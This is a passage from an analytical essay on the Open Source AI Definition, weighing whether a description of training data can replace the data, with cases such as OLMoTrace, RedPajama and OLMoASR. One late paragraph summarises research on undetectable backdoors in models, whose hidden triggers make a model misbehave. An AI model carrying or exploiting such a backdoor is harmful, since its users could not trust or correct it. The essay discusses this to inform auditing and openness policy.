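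Hospitals can also share records with approved researchers without publishing them. MIMIC, a database of de-identified hospital records from Boston, is available to researchers who complete a course on research ethics and sign a data use agreement. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a white paper written with the OSI, recommends data trusts and cooperatives for data that cannot be fully open. Maffulli took part in the work and signed the executive summary. But version 1.0 does not require a hospital to offer supervised access to its records, even when it could.

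### Withhold the data, but use another name

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the organisation behind the four freedoms, accepts most of the medical argument but rejects its conclusion. In a statement quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*, it grants that developers may have "valid moral reasons" to withhold personal medical data, though it would still call the whole application nonfree. Using such an application could be "ethically excusable" if it did a vital job such as diagnosing disease, its software was free, and users could train it further or retrain it from scratch.

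This reply is hard to answer because it separates two questions that Maffulli treated as one. Confidentiality is a good reason for a hospital to keep its records private, but it doesn't show that the resulting model gives users the freedoms that the term "open source" implies. The hospital could still release the same weights, code and description without calling them open source.

In the OSI forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a defender of the OSI called the two positions "very similar". Both organisations do deny that training data is source code in the usual sense, and both accept that some developers have good reason to withhold it. But they disagree about the label, which is the only thing the OSI's definition decides. The FSF has not softened its position since. In slides from 2025, its executive director, Kooyman, wrote that "training data should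 be free" and left open when people may ethically use a system without it. In April 2026, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the FSF listed "complete training inputs" among the things users need.

The obvious alternative name for the hospital to use is "open weights", which has caught on. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from a British open-technology organisation, concludes that the OSAID "did not gain support" and that people now talk about open-weight models instead. But the term would put a hospital that had published all its code and a full account of its data in the same class as a company that had published only weights. Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, told FOSS Force in 2025 that she would rather describe the openness of each component separately. This is more exact, but it doesn't give buyers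 or legislators a single term to use.

A two-tier label would keep more of the information. FOSS Force suggests borrowing from Debian, a Linux distribution with a separate section, "contrib", for free programs that depend on nonfree ones, though it considers this an unsatisfactory compromise. The OSI prefers one minimum standard that others can build stricter rules on. It compares a buyer who insists on open data to Debian, which adds its own conditions to the Open Source Definition.

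The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a registry of open technology that serves the UN's development goals, does require the data. The day after the OSI released version 1.0, *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods* (Nordhaug, 2024) announced that the alliance proposed to keep requiring open training data. Nordhaug argued that a weaker rule for AI could undermine the wider open-data movement, and she wanted to understand new methods of data sharing before allowing exceptions. *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025) sets out the resulting rule, which requires developers to provide their training, validation and testing data under licences that allow anyone to reuse it.

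The rule was still in force in June 2026, when Gimpel and Mirón Torres wrote in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* (2026) that the Digital Public Goods Alliance was reviewing it. They concede that "some genuinely useful systems trained on sensitive data" fail the standard, as Maffulli had predicted. A report for the Asian Development Bank had recommended controlled access for such data, but the alliance did not want to relax its standard before better tools for managing access exist. In October 2026 the alliance published a guide to its standard and launched a collection of AI resources, but mentioned no change to the data rule in either announcement.

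The competing schemes would treat a medical model that comes with everything except its patient records as follows.

| Scheme | Verdict |
|---|---|
| OSAID 1.0 | Open source, if the data information is complete |
| G7 vocabulary | Open source AI, if release is legally or technically impossible, but not the top tier |
| Free Software Foundation | Nonfree, though perhaps ethical to use |
| Digital Public Goods Alliance | Not a digital public good |
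| Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition | Not open source, because he counts training data as source code |

A hospital that lost the OSI's open-source label would lose some prestige, and perhaps some customers or funders who insist on it. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source AI from certain duties, but it sets its own conditions for those exemptions and does not rely on the OSI's label.

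### Developers who simply prefer secrecy

In a remark quoted by FOSS Force, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the definition "allows for secret training data and mechanisms". He was right about the data but wrong about the mechanisms, because developers must release the complete training and data-processing code. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, a co-founder of the database company Percona, objected to sorting data into "obtainable" and "unshareable" at all. In its FAQ, the OSI defines unshareable data as data that cannot be shared "for explainable reasons", such as personally identifiable information, but version 1.0 does not require developers to have a legal reason for withholding data.

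Maffulli's examples cannot justify an exception that wide. The Pile, the EU's copyright exceptions and patient records all involve data that a developer may be unable to publish lawfully, so they do not justify exempting a company that owns its data outright and keeps it private to stay ahead of competitors. The Open Source Initiative has not narrowed the exception in its more recent publications. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes open-source AI as coming with "either the training data or a detailed account" of it, and does not limit the second option to data that the law protects.

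Adding "unless legally impossible" to the text would exclude that company, but not a developer that created the legal barrier itself. A developer that buys medical images can ask the seller for a contract that forbids sharing them, and then truthfully say that it has no right to publish them. To prevent this, the OSI would have to distinguish restrictions that protect patients or authors from those that protect the developer's market position.

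## Can a description of the data replace the data for studying and changing a model?

Maffulli and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) made two separate technical claims. The recipe argument, which Maffulli made for the OSI in mid-2024, is that a skilled person with the code and a full account of the data can build an equivalent system from the same or similar data. The fine-tuning argument, which entered the drafts with version 0.0.9, is that people can change a finished model without the original data by training its weights further.

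The recipe argument fails if teams that follow a good description end up with clearly worse or different models, and the fine-tuning argument fails if people want changes they can't make by adjusting the weights.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) can't justify accepting a description of the data by pointing to fine-tuning alone, because it also requires developers to release their training code. Its FAQ says this is necessary "to preserve the right to fork an AI system". Someone who only fine-tunes can usually manage without the original training code. The requirement makes most sense for people who retrain from scratch, and they need either the data or a description that lets them build a working substitute.

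### What each kind of access allows

| Task | Weights alone | With a full description and code | With the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model | Yes | Yes, with better choices of new data | Yes |
| Retrain after removing some data | No | Only if others can obtain or replace the rest | Yes |
| Audit for bias | Can measure it in the outputs | Can suggest broad causes | Can find the examples responsible, with further work |
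| Find memorised text | Can extract some, often without proof | Can narrow down the likely source | Can confirm a match |
| Check for test questions in the training data | Indirect signs only | Only if others can obtain the data | Yes |
| Trace an output to its source | No | Only if others can obtain the data | Can find matching passages |

The fine-tuning argument fits what most outsiders do. In the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum thread *Training data access*, one participant observed that third parties mostly fine-tune models without the original training set. But the teams that build open models retrain completely for each new version, usually with a larger or cleaner dataset. The participant concluded that only some kinds of modification need the data. According to an OSI weekly summary, another forum member, hartmans, likewise argued that the preferred form for modification depends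 on the user's aims, and ranked the weights first for practical changes.

This is a problem for the OSI because its FAQ says everyone should have the same ability to fork a system as its original developers, and people who can only fine-tune don't have that ability.

A description of the data is enough in the OSI's own example of retraining, because the user wants to leave out the non-public data, which is exactly the data they can't get. In the invented X-ray case, suppose that 500 of the hospital's 30,000 images turn out to have the wrong diagnosis. An outsider can retrain without any of the hospital's images, but can't remove only the 500 bad ones.

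The critics sometimes overstated how much research on bias depends on training data. One participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum asked how researchers could write papers like *Gender Shades* without the training dataset, but Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru wrote that 2018 paper without it. They ran their own set of photographs through commercial gender classifiers and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women. They could measure the bias without the training data or the weights, though the data would have helped them find its source.

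Mo Zhou, who had drafted an unofficial machine-learning policy for Debian, raised a harder case in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, a message to Debian developers in October 2024. If ordinary open-source software started showing advertisements, anyone could delete the advertising code and recompile. But if a model started inserting advertisements into its answers, Zhou argued, only the original developer could diagnose the problem and produce a clean model unless others had the training data. That is too strong, since outsiders could fine-tune the model to stop advertising. But they would have trouble showing that the behaviour was completely gone, and they couldn't look for the documents that caused it.

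Checking training data for test questions matters because a model that has seen a test in training can score well without having the skill it measures. A developer can describe how they removed test questions, but without the data, outsiders have to trust that the removal worked. In practice, developers also disclose too little about overlap between training data and tests. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the pretraining documentation of 41 models and model groups, and none met their criterion for reporting this overlap, though some developers had reported it for selected tests.

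All 14 entries that Islam and Zaman classed as open-source or reproducible gave enough information for others to replicate the data, but none met the criterion for language composition and only three met the one for subject areas. Outsiders can count the languages themselves if they can download the data, but otherwise they depend on what the developer thought to measure.

### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

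The Allen Institute for AI built a tool that shows what people can do with a full dataset. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool compares a model's answer with all the data the model was trained on, which for the largest OLMo 2 model is 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

The team sorted the corpus in advance, somewhat as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool can look up any phrase quickly without reading the whole corpus. For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of text starting there that also appears word for word in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones and keeps those that are long and contain unusual words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Then it fetches up to ten passages for each run and ranks them by relevance. An average answer of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds.

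In one of the team's examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. A user could click on the phrase, see the training documents that contained it, and follow a link to the original web page. In another example, OLMo solved a competition math problem, and the tool found one step of the calculation word for word in the data from the last stage of training.

Nobody can tell from a description alone, such as a list of web crawls and a filtering script, which page contained a given sentence. If all the sources are still available, someone could rebuild the corpus and index it, but only the developer can do this for private data. The developer could run the tool without releasing the data, since only the operator needs the full dataset. That might suit a newspaper, but a hospital would risk showing strangers excerpts of patient records.

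Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the tool as a way to identify and attribute memorised text. But in the survey's example, one of the matches for an answer about Celine Dion is her date of birth, which the model could have learned from any of many pages. The tool also misses text that has changed slightly. In the tests reported in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it did much worse than another method at tracing code passages of more than 15 tokens in which someone had renamed the variables, because each new name broke the word-for-word match.

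So the full data gives researchers good leads on a model's behaviour, though not a complete explanation, and they can't get those leads without it.

### Are the weights like a compiled program?

Critics on the Open Source Initiative's forum often compared a model's weights to a compiled program. In the thread on version 0.0.9, a user called thesteve0 said that if every compiled copy of PostgreSQL, a database program, disappeared, he could rebuild it from the source code, but nobody could recover a model's lost weights without the data. He compared fine-tuning to adding a separate package to a program, and pointed out that it doesn't produce the same weights as training on the old and new data together.

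Another user, Shamar, wanted the full dataset and the random values from training so that others could make an exact copy. He thought a "substantially equivalent" system was a different system. If substantial equivalence were enough, he wrote, Google Chrome would be open source because people have the source code of Chromium, the open browser Google bases it on. Paul Barker (2024), who blogs about Linux and open source, also concluded that the OSI's definition would not achieve its aim of identifying systems that people can freely study and modify.

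In *Training data access*, a participant replied that a trained model is not even analogous to binary code. Anyone with the weights and the model's architecture knows exactly which calculations it performs, even without knowing the training data. But they don't know why those calculations produce a particular answer, and the participant doubted that even complete retraining would reveal that.

The analogy holds for rebuilding a model but not for changing it. Programmers rarely improve a program by editing its compiled form, but people routinely fine-tune models and get useful results. However, being able to see a model's calculations doesn't make the model easy to study, just as being able to read a compiled program's instructions doesn't make the program easy to study.

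Shamar's demand for an exact copy may also be impossible to meet, even with all the data. Chips round numbers slightly differently and may add them in a different order, and these small differences can grow over a long training run. This is a good reason not to require identical weights but a weak reason for withholding the data, because a second run on the same data at least gives the model the same material to learn from.

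Shamar also argued that people need the data for security, and cited a 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The paper, by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, only partly supports him. In one of its constructions, even someone with both the model and its training data cannot detect the backdoor, because the attacker tampers only with the random values used in training. Releasing the data would not expose this kind of backdoor, although people could avoid it by using the data to retrain the model with their own random values.

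### Whisper and the controlled experiment

Sam Johnston based his objection on Whisper, a speech-recognition model he had just used to transcribe the OSI's town halls. OpenAI released Whisper's code and weights under an open-source licence, so anyone may use and share it. But Johnston found almost nothing about its training data beyond links to third-party sources and a file of subtitles for a few dozen clips from a television show. He concluded that people could do little to study Whisper or to modify it beyond limited fine-tuning.

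Johnston wrongly called Whisper exactly the kind of system the OSI wanted to certify. OpenAI had not published the code it used for training and data processing, which the draft Johnston was criticising already required. Whisper is a good example of what people lack when they have only weights, but it doesn't show what they would lack with complete data information.

Zhou joined the discussion with an argument that does apply to complete data information. Suppose a researcher changes Whisper's training code, trains on different data and gets a better model. The improvement might come from the new code or from the new data, and without the original data the researcher can't tell which. Zhou calls a model released under an open licence with hidden training data "ToxicCandy".

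The researcher can instead train two models on the substitute data, one with the original code and one with the changed code, and compare them. This controlled experiment shows whether the change helps on the new data, but not whether it would have improved the original Whisper. It also requires a second training run, which the researcher could have skipped if OpenAI had released the data. Zhou was right that withholding data makes research harder, but it doesn't make controlled experiments impossible.

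### Attempts to rebuild a dataset from its description

In *Training data access*, one participant claimed that people can "definitely not exchange" one training dataset for another and hope for similar results. Three teams have tried something close to such an exchange, but none designed their work to test Maffulli's claim or had a data description as complete as the OSAID requires.

In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to recreate the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta's report had about one paragraph on each of seven sources, but left out which snapshots of the web Meta had used, how it had built the classifier that picked out good pages, and what score a page needed. The team had to guess these details. For example, they set the passing score so that they ended up with about as much web text as Meta. They first included Books3, a collection of books, but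 took it down because of copyright problems. The finished dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens.

Weber and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points lower than LLaMA's on HELM, a set of 16 language tests. On another set of eight tests the two averages were almost identical, at 68.8%, because LLaMA did unusually badly on one test of easy science questions. It was about two points ahead on average across the other seven. The researchers blame both the gaps in Meta's description and their own older chips, which didn't support the number format that modern training recipes rely on for stability. They had to use another format and a lower learning rate, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the data.

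The OSAID requires developers to release their data-processing code, which would disclose most of the missing details. RedPajama is therefore stronger evidence against short descriptions than against Maffulli's full recipe. Books3 is the exception, because better documentation would not have solved the copyright problem.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, did better with a different model. OpenAI had trained CLIP, which matches images to text, on 400 million pairs of images and captions. It had disclosed how it drew up 500,000 search terms and that it kept at most 20,000 pairs for each, but not which websites it used or all the thresholds. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used Common Crawl instead and estimated the missing thresholds.

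They kept the model's design and training schedule fixed, so that only the data differed. Their version classified 70.8% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's. With a larger model the lead was smaller, at 76.2% against 75.5%. The recipe's limit on pairs per term raised a smaller model's accuracy from 60.8% to 65.5%.

This is good evidence that a precise rule for selecting data can be more useful than the original files, at least when the web offers plenty of substitutes. But the rule doesn't help much with studying CLIP. About 114,000 of the search terms had no matches in the team's collection, so their model probably wasn't trained on examples of some of those things. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which terms were missing from CLIP's original data.

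The newest of the three attempts concerns Whisper, the model Johnston had complained about. For *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) collected 3 million hours of English audio with transcripts from the public internet and filtered it down to 1 million. They copied Whisper's architecture but had to write their own training and data-processing code. Their medium-sized model got 12.8% of words wrong on short recordings, compared with 12.4% for Whisper's. On long recordings, the figures were 11.0% and 10.5%.

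The two models differ more on some test sets than they do on average. The new model did better on one set of telephone calls, getting 14.3% of words wrong against Whisper's 16.2%, but worse on CHiME-6, a set of noisy recordings of dinner parties, where it got 28.5% wrong against Whisper's 25.3%. The two might not be equivalent for someone who needs to transcribe recordings like those in CHiME-6.

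The work on CLIP and Whisper shows that skilled teams can match a model's average performance without its original data, even from a poor description, so the forum participant was wrong on that point. But all three attempts relied mostly on public web material, which is abundant. They are weak evidence about a model trained on hospital records, where substitute data may be scarce or come from a different kind of patient. Teams are also more likely to publish a successful reconstruction than a failed one.

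In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (October 2026) had AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from published papers and the original training data. They supplied the data because they expected different data to be "a major source of variance". The agents matched the simpler tools on the chosen measures but did not clearly reproduce the most complex one. The test shows how well a description can replace code, but not whether it can replace data, so it does not directly support the recipe argument.

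### Who decides what is equivalent?

The rebuilding attempts also show why some critics found the Open Source Initiative's test too vague. In the thread on version 0.0.9, a participant in the OSI's drafting process asked what "equivalent" means and how much latitude "substantially" allows. Like earlier critics, the participant also found "sufficiently detailed" too vague. Version 1.0 still uses both "substantially equivalent" and "sufficiently detailed".

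The OSI has since answered part of this objection by requiring a complete description and listing what it must contain. A reviewer can check whether a developer has named its sources and published its filtering code. It is much harder to check whether that information is enough to build an equivalent system, because the OSAID sets no threshold for equivalence. RedPajama's 4.1-point gap on HELM might or might not be small enough. Finding out by experiment would also be expensive. Weber and colleagues used 3,072 processors of a US government supercomputer to train their larger model.

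The OSI could make the test easier to apply by specifying how closely a rebuilt system has to match the original, and on which measures. But a model has many uses, and a developer would have an incentive to choose measures that almost any competent rebuild would meet. Requiring the data would avoid this problem, since a reviewer can check that files are available without training a model.

The same participant warned that developers could use synthetic data, meaning data generated by a program, to hide their real sources. For example, a company might train one model on pirated books, have it write millions of new texts, and train a second model only on those. The company could then accurately describe the second model's training data as synthetic and publish the code that generated it, without mentioning the books. The OSAID has this weakness, but a rule requiring full release would have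 it too, because the company could publish every synthetic text without revealing what the first model was trained on.
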